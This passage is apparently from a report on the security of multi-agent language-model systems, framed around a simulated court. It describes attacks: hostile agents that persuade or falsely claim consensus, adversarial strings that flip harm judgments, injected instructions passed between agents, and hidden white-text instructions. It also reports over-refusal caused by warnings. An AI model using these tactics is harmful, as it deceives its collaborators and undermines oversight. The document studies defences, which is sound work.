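- $\gamma_i$ is the weight that the agent keeps on its first opinion.
- $\alpha_i$ determines how much of the remaining weight goes to the agent's own current opinion instead of its neighbours' opinions.
- $w_{ij}$ is the share of its trust in neighbours that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. These shares add up to 1.

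In a constructed example, three honest agents start at 0, meaning they are sure a statement is false, and one attacker stays at 1, meaning it is sure the statement is true. Every agent can read all the others' messages. Each honest agent puts a weight of 0.2 on its first opinion and divides the other 0.8 equally among the other three agents, with $\alpha_i = 0$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

The honest agents are identical, so they always share the same opinion, $x$. After the first round of discussion it is $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.27$. It then rises to 0.41 and 0.48 as each honest agent hears from two others that have also moved. It settles where another round would change nothing:

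$$x = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,x\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.267}{0.467} = 0.57$$

The attacker's own messages account for only 0.27 of that. The remaining 0.30 comes from honest agents repeating a weaker version of the attacker's opinion to each other.

| Weight on first opinion | Trust in the attacker | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|---|
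| 0 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

Raising the weight on first opinions to 0.5 and cutting trust in the attacker to 0.1 have almost the same effect. If the agents then voted, with any opinion above 0.5 counting as "true", the attacker would win all three honest agents' votes in the first two rows and none in the last two. A modest change in how the agents weigh opinions can therefore reverse the group's decision.

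The attacker's influence also depends on how the agents are connected. Suppose the honest agents keep a weight of 0.2 on their first opinions. If the attacker is the hub of a star and the honest agents can hear only it, they settle at 0.80. If an honest agent is the hub and the attacker is one of three outer agents, the hub settles at 0.47 and the two honest outer agents at 0.37. Adding honest agents also reduces the attacker's influence. Seven honest agents settle at 0.36 when all the agents are connected and trust each other equally.

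Making agents more stubborn also makes them keep their first opinion when it is wrong. Reducing trust in the attacker avoids this, but somebody has to identify the attacker first.

### How well the model describes real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the equation on groups of agents that answered multiple-choice questions, half about common sense and half about choosing the right software tool. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. After each of ten rounds, every agent reported how likely it thought each answer was. The researchers later fitted the equation to these reports, and the agents never saw it.

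The equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those opinions, depending on the language model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and forecast the last three, it explained 77% to 97%. The fit was close for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, and least close for the small Ministral-3-14B.

Two features of the test may have made the equation's forecasts more accurate. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well in the last three rounds. The agents' profiles also specified how readily they should change their minds and how assertively they should argue, and these traits are close to the quantities in the equation.

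The results fit the prediction about the attacker's position well. In groups of six, averaged over all the models, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% when all agents were connected to one another, and 24% with the attacker as an outer agent. The success measure resembles the one in the trading study. It counts honest agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one, and covers only questions that every honest agent would have answered correctly at the end without an attacker.

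A more skilful attacker can do more damage without being the hub. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a hostile agent to mislead three honest ones that ran on a small Qwen3.5 model. Among other tactics, the hostile agent learned to claim that the group had already agreed on the wrong answer. After three rounds of debate on exam questions, the honest agents' accuracy was 25.4%, compared with 68.9% without an attack. A monitoring model that read the debates identified the hostile agent only 13% of the time.

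Ju and colleagues also found that the harm this attacker could do depended on which agents it was connected to. In a separate game, where agents tried to agree on a position along a line, the attacker did the most harm when it could reach every honest agent. It had no effect when its only link was to one agent at the end of a chain.

Hostile agents can keep a group from reaching a decision without taking it over, which would be harmful enough in many systems. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), eight honest agents tried to reach agreement in a group that also included one to four hostile ones. The hostile agents mostly prevented any agreement and rarely steered the group to a corrupted value. The study used only one hostile strategy, so a better-trained attacker might have steered the group more often.

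### Trust that depends on past answers

In their defence, Abedini and colleagues try to identify the attacker by its mistakes. The system's owner occasionally asks the agents questions the owner already knows the answers to, and records each agent's answer before that agent hears from the others. Software then labels every message with its sender's trust score, and the agents are told to follow the most trusted senders instead of the majority.

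In the warm-up version, the owner scores the agents on ten questions before the real work begins. Each score is the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In another version, every agent starts with the same score, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. A combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with the random checks.

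An attacker can defeat the warm-up by answering those ten questions correctly and lying afterwards. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up; attacker lies throughout | Warm-up; attacker answers it correctly | Warm-up and random checks; attacker answers the warm-up correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
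| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up defence worked against an attacker that always lied, but it helped an attacker that didn't always lie. On GPT-OSS-120B, the second attacker succeeded about ten times as often as it did with no defence, because the honest agents were following instructions to believe the most trusted sender.

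Abedini and colleagues call the combined version an effective countermeasure. Their results support this for Ministral and Qwen3, but for the other three models, the attacker did better against the combined defence than against no defence. They assumed, as a worst case, that the attacker knows when the warm-up takes place, which a real attacker might not.

Trust scores also require questions with known answers, which are hard to find in a court. An attacker that cares about only one case could answer every other question honestly and keep a perfect record until that case came up. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker would be harder to stop.

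Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents on examples of the attack, which restored their accuracy under attack to 68.8%. Three existing methods of filtering messages raised it to only 32–46%. But the researchers didn't retrain their attacker to get around any of these defences.

### An attacker who knows only one agent

Some attackers control none of the agents but have a copy of the model that one agent runs on. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this is enough to change a group's decision. In the main test, agents discussed whether a dangerous request was harmful or safe. The attacker added a string of characters to the request and succeeded if the agents concluded that the request was safe.

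A program searched for the string by simulating a debate between the known model and a stubborn opponent, favouring strings that kept the known model on the wrong side. When the known model, Qwen2, was paired with Llama 3, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 72.9% for a string developed without the simulated opponent.

The result depended heavily on the other agent. With Qwen2 as the known model, both agents had to agree on the wrong answer:

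| Model of the second agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Another copy of Qwen2 | 98.6% |
| Llama 3 | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 | 57.6% |
| Mistral | 20.1% |
| Guanaco | 15.3% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% |

Larger groups resisted the attack better. Liu and colleagues kept one Qwen2 agent and added copies of Llama 3, with a majority vote for groups of three or more. The attack's success rate fell from 96.5% with two agents to 64.6% with three, 35.4% with six, 22.2% with eleven and 9.4% with 101.

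Group size alone doesn't explain the decline in the attack's success. When agents running the model known to the attacker made up a third of the group, the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time with three agents and 72.5% with fifteen. A developer who adds more copies of that model may therefore gain no protection.

The string was part of the request under discussion, so in some of these successes it may have misled the other agents directly, without one agent having to persuade them. In the group of 101, at least 50 Llama 3 agents had to reach the wrong answer for the attack to work. The models were small and are now old. A filter that looks for improbable text caught many of the strings but was largely ineffective against attacks written in more natural language.

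### A hostile prosecutor, clerk or judge

A hostile prosecutor in the simulated court most resembles the hostile researcher in the trading firm, which faced an honest opponent and still changed about half of the decisions it could change. How much advocacy alone would sway the judge depends on the model that plays the judge. The prosecutor would probably do best with claims the defendant can't answer, such as one supported by a document the defendant never received.

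A hostile clerk is the hub for information in the filings, and the hub was the attacker's most effective position in Abedini and colleagues' tests. But honest agents with their own evidence can weaken a false claim as they pass it along. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) shifted one agent's judgment by showing it a selection of social media comments about recall votes in Taiwan. More than half of the shift had disappeared by the third agent in the chain, because each agent discounted the judgment it received when that judgment differed from its own reading of the evidence.

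The judge in the simulated court never opens the filings, so in the terms of the opinion model it has no first opinion about their contents to hold on to. The clerk is its main source, and if the clerk's summary is false, only the parties' arguments can change the judge's mind. If the judge opened a few filings at random, it could check the summary against them, but it would also be exposed to any text planted in them.

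A hostile judge doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the harness carries out its orders. The honest prosecutor, defendant and clerk can't affect the result, much as the trading firm's analysts couldn't overrule its risk manager. When the agent with the final decision is honest, it is a good target for hostile agents in other roles. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that such an agent became less accurate when it had more hostile peers, or when those peers were more capable or wrote longer arguments.

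The court could replace the judge with three judges who vote. Suppose one is hostile and each honest judge has an independent 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict. The hostile judge needs only one honest judge to be wrong, which happens $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the time. If all three judges were honest, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. In a case so close that each honest judge is equally likely to go either way, the hostile judge's side wins 75% of the time. Voting would therefore help least in cases like the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, where even experienced judges disagree.

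Another option is to have a second agent, the reviewer, approve each of the judge's orders before the harness carries it out. A hostile judge then couldn't release a sealed record alone. A hostile reviewer could block every order, but it is easier to recover from a delayed order than from a disclosed record. The two agents should run on different models, since text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead another.

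## Defences, and which attacks each one stops

An attacker may mislead a reviewing agent too, so several recent defences leave the final check to ordinary software, which can trace who influenced an action or limit what each agent may do. Other defences compare the answers of several agents, or make agents less likely to trust what they read.

### Permissions that follow the text

The attacks on coding tools worked because a planted sentence gained authority when one agent passed it to another. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a system in which text instead keeps the limits of whoever wrote it. If an agent reads text by someone who isn't allowed to send payments, the agent isn't allowed to send payments based on that text.

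They use the word "principal" for anyone who can write information, including users and other agents. Let $I(a)$ be the set of principals who influenced an action $a$, and let $P_t(u,a)$ mean that principal $u$ has permission for that action at time $t$. The action escalates privilege if

$$\exists\, u \in I(a) : \neg P_t(u,a),$$

that is, if at least one person or agent who influenced it lacked the right to do it. He, Chen and colleagues used a similar term for a change in a text's label, whereas this definition concerns what the agent does.

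Conflux enforces the rule as follows:

1. The harness records the author of every text that the agent reads.
2. Anything the agent writes inherits all the authors whose text the agent had read.
3. When the agent proposes an action, software outside the model lists everyone whose text reached the proposal.
4. The software looks up each of them in the organisation's existing list of who may do what. It allows the action only if they all have permission.
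5. It repeats the check immediately before the action runs, in case a permission has changed.

A text with an unknown author blocks the action. Reading more text can take permissions away from an agent but never add any.

Suppose Ava may create calendar events and asks an agent to create one. The software allows it unless the agent has also read a document by an outsider who may not create events. It then refuses even if the document is harmless, because it checks the author's permissions and doesn't need to recognise an attack.

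A filter that sees only the text can't enforce a rule that depends on who wrote it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt imagine two documents with identical wording, one written by an authorised person and the other by an attacker. The filter must treat them alike, so it either blocks the authorised person or lets the attacker through.

They also prove that the system never escalates privilege if, among other conditions, its records name everyone who influenced each action. That condition is hard to meet. An attacker who controls a gateway between agents could deliver one honest message and hold back another that contradicts it. The records would name the author of the delivered message but not the attacker who chose which message to deliver. The proof also doesn't cover sending messages, or agents that delegate to each other or collude.

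The experimental evidence is thin. The most useful test used 351 symbolic cases with no language model, and compared three ways of recording influence:

| Whom the records name | Legitimate tasks completed, of 208 | Escalations that got through, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user who made the request | 208 | 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 173 | 0 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 208 | 0 |

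Cautious records were enough for security, but they blocked 35 legitimate tasks. The researchers also ran agents on a standard prompt-injection benchmark, but those agents only read data, so the runs couldn't test whether Conflux stops a harmful action.

### A sealed record in the simulated court

Suppose an outsider publishes a web page that asks for the release of a sealed record. The prosecutor copies the request into a filing, the clerk includes it in the summary, and the judge proposes to release the record. The software lists the outsider, the prosecutor, the clerk and the judge. It refuses the release because, of these four, only the judge may release records.

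It would also refuse if the outsider had played no part, because the judge always reads the clerk's summary and the parties' arguments, and neither the clerk nor the parties may issue orders. Applied literally, the rule would prevent the court from making any order.

The court's developer could fix this by listing who may influence each kind of order, as well as who may issue it. For sealed records, the list could include the clerk and both parties but no outsiders. A party could then still ask for a record, but the request planted on the web page would fail.

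The rule is harder to apply to verdicts. A genuine delivery record from a courier's website also has an outside author, so a court that hears evidence from the web must let outsiders influence its verdicts. This also lets in the forged delivery record in the case of the stolen shipment. The rule works well for actions that outsiders should never affect, but it helps little when a judge has to weigh what outsiders wrote.

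Changing the order of work can avoid some refusals. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a task with two actions, each of which needs a document written by a different person. If the agent reads both documents first, the software refuses both actions. If it reads one document, acts, and then reads the other in a separate branch, both actions can go ahead. The judge could likewise rule on the sealed record before it reads any material from the web.

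### Credentials that shrink at each hop

Another approach limits what an agent can do regardless of what it has read. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker completely controls the agent's output and ask whether the agent can then exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it.

Their design uses a broker, a piece of software that issues credentials and checks every action:

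1. A user grants the first agent a credential for a task.
2. When that agent delegates part of the task, the broker issues a new credential. The new one may contain additional restrictions, but it can't remove any.
3. The broker ties the new credential to the receiving agent's software identity and gives it a short lifetime, so a thief gains little by copying it.
4. Before each action, the broker checks the credential without consulting a model, and logs the chain of delegations back to the user.
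5. If the user revokes a credential, every credential derived from it stops working.

This would have stopped the payment in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example. The credential itself would have included the user's read-only limit, so the orchestrator would have had no permission to make payments that it could pass on.

Dantuluri and Sundi turned these ideas into eight requirements and checked how many of them common tools meet by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none. MCP's authorisation rules fully met one (short-lived credentials) and partly met five. They don't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another. The exact count for MCP is doubtful because a second table in the paper rates it differently on three requirements.

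None of the nine existing standards in the study meets all eight requirements alone, although some meet the hardest ones. Macaroons, a type of credential that Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, already let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. The study ran an attack only on LangGraph and assessed the other tools from their code or specifications.

The researchers then tested their broker in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on a credential unchanged, a compromised subagent could take all 8,100. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5 across 2,000 scenarios. That figure reflects the size of the tasks the researchers gave it. The more general result is that the number of actions an attacker can take stays the same as the environment grows. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, a negligible delay compared with a call to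 a language model. The test didn't use a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

The scheme prevents authority from growing as it is passed along, but it allows an agent to pass on everything it holds, so a developer still has to decide the least authority each task needs. Even with the narrowest credential, a hijacked agent can misuse the powers its job requires. For example, a compromised clerk can write a false summary because its job requires permission to write the summary.

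### A compromised reviewer with a valid key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the agent that approves actions is compromised. A researcher agent collected information, a validator approved or rejected proposed actions, and an executor carried out the approved ones on a database of email records. The test used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

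In the main attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and held the secret key the system used to sign approvals. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. The researchers then added two checks before the executor. One verified that the approval carried a valid signature for that task, and the other, a policy check, independently determined whether the action was permitted. With both checks in place, no unsafe action got through, although the validator still approved them all.

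The policy check stopped every unsafe action when used alone, while every unsafe action ran under the signature check alone because the attacker could sign its own approvals. Signatures still help against attackers who don't have the key and against messages altered in transit, but this experiment didn't test an attacker without the key.

The perfect score may overstate how well the defence works, because the first policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to grade the trials and could hardly have been wrong. They therefore wrote a second policy by hand, listing the data each type of action may access, and it also stopped every unsafe action. However, the same team wrote the tasks and both policies, and tested only one model.

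In other systems, writing the policy is likely to be the difficult part. The court's developer could easily write a rule against orders that release a protected witness's name, but nobody can write a list of the correct verdicts.

### Permission to use a tool, and on whose behalf

Many frameworks control agents with a list of the tools each one may use. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that such a list is the wrong check, because it determines whether an agent may issue refunds at all, but not whether it may refund a particular amount to a particular account for a particular user.

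Suppose the defendant is allowed to see its own medical record and the prosecutor is not. The judge needs a tool that releases records, so the tool is on the judge's list. But the list allows the judge to use the tool for either of them, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let developers limit the available tools, but by default none checked the values that a model put into a call before running it. In a demonstration on LangChain, a model's output redirected a merchant's payouts to the attacker's account, and the toolkit carried out the change.

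His remedy, ScopeGate, blocks a call unless it passes several tests. The tool must be on the list, restricted values such as account numbers must be on an approved list, and payments must stay below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read why each call was blocked and try again. It allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test.

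ScopeGate solves only part of the problem its author describes. Its published procedure checks the account being paid but not who wanted the payment. If a stranger's email leads an agent to pay a supplier on the approved list, ScopeGate allows the call. Checking on whose behalf the agent is acting would require something like Conflux's records of influence, or a credential that carries the user's limits.

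### Choosing the answer closest to the others

Credentials and permissions can't stop a compromised agent from giving false information while doing its job. One defence is to give several agents the same job and combine their answers, but an attacker can exploit the rule used to combine them. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) built an attack on existing aggregation rules, then proposed a rule to withstand it.

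In their systems, a manager splits a task and sends each part to a group of ten agents with the same role. The attacker controls two agents in one group and prepares their answers with a response manipulation attack:

1. A language model writes several candidate answers.
2. The attacker's own copy of the manager combines each candidate with honest answers, or with imitations of them.
3. Another model scores the results and explains why each candidate worked or failed.
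4. The attacker keeps the two best candidates, writes four new versions of each, and repeats the process for up to 15 rounds.

The attack worked well against every existing rule tested. One of those rules has several models score each answer and picks the one with the best overall score. On legal tasks, an attacker who knew the rule, the manager's model and the honest answers made this system give a wrong result 94% of the time, and a result the attacker had chosen 81% of the time. An attacker who knew none of these things still caused a wrong result 61% of the time on news tasks when the manager simply summarised the answers.

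The new rule, SecMAS, ignores how convincing an answer is and picks the one that most resembles enough of the others. It turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. If a group has $m$ agents and at most $f$ are hostile, the score of answer $r_k$ is

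$$S(r_k) = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l),$$

where $e_k$ is the answer's vector and $N_k$ contains the $m-f-2$ other answers most similar to it. SecMAS chooses the answer with the highest score.

When two of ten agents are attackers, each answer's score depends on its six nearest neighbours. An honest answer's six neighbours can all be honest, because there are seven other honest answers. There is only one other hostile answer, so at least five of a hostile answer's neighbours are honest. To score well, a hostile answer has to resemble the honest ones, which defeats the purpose of the attack.

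SecMAS kept attack success at or below about 2% in every scenario, even when the attacker optimised its answers against SecMAS itself. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the other rules. The main drawback is having to run ten agents when one might have been enough.

### What the guarantee needs

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If every honest answer has a cosine similarity above $1-\epsilon$ with the correct one, then the chosen answer has a similarity above $1 - C^2\epsilon$, where

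$$C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

For ten agents and two attackers, $C^2$ is about 10.2. If the honest answers are all within 0.01 of perfect similarity, the chosen answer is within about 0.10 of it. But even without an attack, the systems' final answers had an average similarity of only about 0.78 with the correct ones. If the individual answers were no closer than that, the formula would give a minimum below −1, the lowest possible cosine, so it would guarantee nothing. The experiments are better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem.

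The attacker's false answers in the experiments were also very different from the truth. They had a similarity of only about 0.3 with the results that the system gave when nobody attacked it. A small change that could easily decide a legal case, such as a different date or an added "not", might leave the vectors almost identical. Wang and colleagues don't report how SecMAS handles such changes.

The formula works only if $m > 2f+1$, so even one hostile agent requires a group of at least four. The simulated court has only one prosecutor, one clerk and one judge, so no role has enough agents. When Wang and colleagues reduced each group to a single agent, the attack succeeded every time, because the manager had no other answer to compare. The court also couldn't treat the prosecutor and the defendant as a group, because their job is to disagree.

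Employing four clerks and four judges would help protect a court against one compromised clerk, but less against a forged document that all four clerks read. SecMAS finds the typical answer, which is wrong if the same forgery has misled most of the honest agents.

### What suspicion costs

The remaining defences are meant to make agents harder to fool. Developers can train models to rank instructions, with results that vary with the model and the task, or they can warn the agents.

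*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. The attacker sent a malicious instruction to one agent, which could pass it on to the others in its own words. The attack succeeded if an agent told the laboratory's robot to run an explosive reaction.

Some agents received a warning about malicious messages in their standing instructions. Others received a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled such a message. Each defence had a passive version, meant only to make agents refuse the message, and an active version, meant to make them also try to stop it from spreading. The researchers sent agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted, to check whether the defences made agents refuse those too.

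| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings prevented some explosions, although on GPT-3.5 both made explosions more common. The warnings also made the agents refuse far more harmless requests. With the active warning, one version of GPT-4o went from accepting 92% of these requests to 17%. The vaccines did not measurably increase such refusals, perhaps because an example showed the agents what to refuse, while a warning made them treat anything unusual as suspect.

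These numbers come from tests on models from 2024 or earlier, with an attacker who didn't adapt to the defences. The measure of cooperation was also narrow, since an agent that accepts an odd request isn't necessarily good at working with others. The results still show that testing security alone can mislead, because such a test would have made the warnings look like a success.

An attacker can also exploit a validator's caution to block legitimate tasks. In a second attack by Safin and colleagues, a document contained a forged approval for whatever task the agents were doing. The attack never got an unsafe action past the validator, but it made the validator reject about half of the legitimate tasks. A party that wanted to delay a case could plant suspicious text to cause such rejections.

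Safin and colleagues reduced the problem with an observer, an extra agent that deleted forged approvals before the validator saw them. Wrongly blocked tasks fell from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them. The forged approvals were blatant, so an observer would probably miss more if the attacker wrote them more carefully.

### Measuring whether a message deserves trust

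A system can also judge each message before delivering it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes six small classifiers trained on the patterns of attention that a model gives to each message. They recognise messages that are false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system discards any message that a classifier flags, and uses a web search to help check doubtful facts.

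On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the classifiers caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of honest ones. The classifiers also cut the success rate of a version of the agent-in-the-middle attack that aims to stop the system from doing its task, from 74–95% to 14–25%. The paper reports that accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than two points, but its own results show losses of up to 4.1 points.

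In another version, the system removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This found the responsible agent in every test and limited the agent-in-the-middle attack's success rate to at most 2.5%. But the flagged agent in that attack is honest, so removing it protects the others but also loses the system a worker. An agent that lies only occasionally would stay below the threshold, just as a patient attacker defeated the trust scores that Abedini and colleagues tested.

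The six criteria don't suit a court very well. Advocates are supposed to be one-sided, so a bias filter might discard honest arguments from both parties. A web search can't reveal whether the defendant privately conceded a point.

### An argument that passes every check

Suppose the prosecutor in the simulated court has a much better advocate than the defendant. It cites only genuine documents, gives no instructions to the judge's model, and wins a close case by arguing well. The access controls would treat this as follows:

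- The parties may influence a verdict, so Conflux allows it.
- The prosecutor's credential covers filing documents and making arguments, and the judge's covers giving verdicts.
- The policy check allows a conviction, because convicting is one of the things a judge may do.
- Every signature is valid, and every message arrives unaltered.

These answers are all correct. Access controls determine who may influence a decision and what the decision may do, but they don't measure whether the influence was greater than the reasons justified. In Suttle and Lillis's experiments, stronger advocates had an advantage that no credential would have removed.

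The same gap lets through a much worse attack, the white text that the plaintiff in Connecticut hid in his motion. He was a genuine party asking for an order that the court had the power to make. Access controls can't distinguish his hidden instruction from an argument, because the same permitted person submits both to get the same permitted result. Software could filter out the white text by giving the model only what a person would see on the page, but this wouldn't stop an instruction in ordinary print.

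Adding judges helps only if they respond differently to the same argument. If an argument sways most of them, SecMAS will pick the ruling that argument led them to. A more suspicious judge might resist the argument, but it might also dismiss a good one from a party that deserves to win.

The table shows which attacks each defence stops. Entries marked "tested" are based on the experiments above, and the others on how each defence works.

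| Attack | Permissions that follow the text | Limited credentials and policy checks | Secure aggregation | Wary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction that one agent delegates to another | Stops actions the outsider may not influence | Limit it to the receiving agent's powers | Helps if few agents in the group read it | Catch some, and refuse honest requests too (tested) |
| Forged record or false report | Stops forbidden actions, but not false beliefs | Limit actions, but not false beliefs | Helps if most agents have better evidence | Catch some |
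| Message altered in transit | Fails if the records omit the interceptor | Limit the damage | Helps if it changes few answers | Catch most on a small model (tested) |
| Compromised agent that exceeds its role | Stops it if the records are complete | Stop it (tested) | Doesn't control actions | May notice |
| Compromised agent that lies within its role | Doesn't stop it | Don't stop it | Stops it if enough of the group is honest (tested) | Catch frequent liars (tested), but not patient ones |
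| Sensible rules that combine badly | Doesn't stop it | Stop it only if a policy covers the combination | Doesn't help, since every copy has the same rules | Rarely notice |
| Harm divided among several messages | Stops it if any contributor lacks permission | Limit the damage | Doesn't help if every agent gets the same messages | Rarely notice, since each part looks harmless |
| Hidden instruction from a party | Doesn't stop it | Don't stop it if the order is permitted | Helps only if most judges ignore it | Catch some |
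| Persuasive, permitted argument | Doesn't stop it | Don't stop it | Helps only if most judges resist it | May resist it, but may also reject good arguments |

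## What an evaluation would need to measure

The experiments that tested these defences used different systems, attacks and definitions of success, so their results can't be ranked against each other. A benchmark, a fixed set of tests that researchers can run on many systems, removes part of this problem. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, November 2025) is one of the first benchmarks for multi-agent systems.

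### TAMAS

TAMAS covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each field has a team of four agents. The legal team, for example, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The benchmark contains 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks, ten of each of the following types in every field:

- **Direct prompt injection:** the attacker adds an instruction to the user's own request.
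- **Impersonation:** the request falsely claims the approval of someone in authority.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** a tool returns text that contains an instruction.
- **Byzantine agent:** one agent gives false or useless answers, or none.
- **Colluding agents:** two agents cooperate to cause harm.
- **Contradicting agents:** two agents with similar jobs deliberately give conflicting answers to derail the task.

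The researchers ran ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, on AutoGen, and seven of the ten on CrewAI. The table gives average attack success rates on AutoGen.

| Attack | Orchestrator | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
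| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Collusion counted as successful only if both agents did their part. At least one agent did its part in 10% to 48% of runs, depending on the model and the arrangement.

The two most successful attacks in TAMAS put the harmful request in the user's message, so they might work just as well on an agent working alone. TAMAS doesn't include that comparison, so its highest figures are weak evidence about trust between agents. Its contradicting agents are hostile and have orders to disagree. TAMAS doesn't test honest agents whose sensible rules conflict, as in the case of the unserved document.

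Kavathekar and colleagues sort each attacked run into four outcomes: immediate refusal ($A_1$), later refusal ($A_2$), an attempt that fails ($A_3$) and a successful attack ($A_4$). With each outcome as a percentage of runs, the safety score is

$$\text{safety} = A_1 + 0.5A_2 - 0.5A_3 - A_4$$

The score ranges from −100 to 100 before the researchers rescale it. An attack that fails without a refusal lowers the score. When colluding agents attacked GPT-4 under an orchestrator, their attacks failed 96% of the time, but the score was −52 because no agent refused. None of the four outcomes covers the case where honest agents ignore the attack and finish the user's task correctly.

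A second score, effective robustness, combines safety with performance on harmless tasks. It uses the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{2 \times \text{safety} \times \text{performance}}{\text{safety} + \text{performance}}$$

The researchers report that CrewAI was safer than AutoGen. For systems with an orchestrator, that difference comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more often on CrewAI. The six other models that ran on both frameworks had an average safety score of 30.5 on CrewAI and 30.9 on AutoGen.

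TAMAS tests no defences, and its attackers don't adapt to the system they face. It also includes an agent that relied only on persuasion, which never succeeded. That may be more because the attacker was weak than because the defence was strong, since the hostile agent that Ju and colleagues trained to persuade others did great damage.

### Later benchmarks

Several of these gaps have since narrowed. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 attacks with ordinary tasks to make 1,356 test cases for six multi-agent systems. The attacks enter through outside inputs, an agent's profile or messages between agents. The benchmark also tests defences and measures how well each system performs its tasks with and without an attack.

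Those performance figures affect how the attack success rates should be interpreted. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, one attack aimed at taking over the system never succeeded against CAMEL. But CAMEL answered only 7% of the questions correctly without an attack, and An and colleagues conclude that it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The defences had uneven effects too. On programming tasks with MetaGPT, the AGrail defence cut the success rate of takeover attacks from 79% to 12%, but it also cut performance without an attack from 58% to 7%. Repeating the user's task after outside text cut the success rate of takeovers from 79% to 10% but raised that of data theft from 60% to 72%. A benchmark that tested only takeovers would have missed that increase.

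*ACIArena* used GPT-4o and two smaller models, all now old. It refined its attacks against the systems but did not refine them against the defences. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) addresses this second weakness with 21 scenarios in which an attacking model writes new attacks for each defender. The researchers also replay successful attacks unchanged to test whether they work again on the same target and whether they transfer to others.

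### Agents that pass alone

Testing each agent separately takes fewer resources than testing a whole system, but it can miss failures that arise when one agent relies on another. Wang and Mannby asked five strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, to turn another agent's report into a final answer. The models made no errors in 780 trials when the report was accurate. When the reporting agent had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. They made no errors when they could read the original source, so the errors came from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

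Agents that each pass a test with a standard partner can still be unsafe with one another. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives an example in which a regulator publishes a set of agents for developers to test against. A simple illustration is two agents that each wait for the other side to speak first. Both work well with a published agent that always starts, but together they wait forever. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to test how agents interact even if each has already passed on its own.

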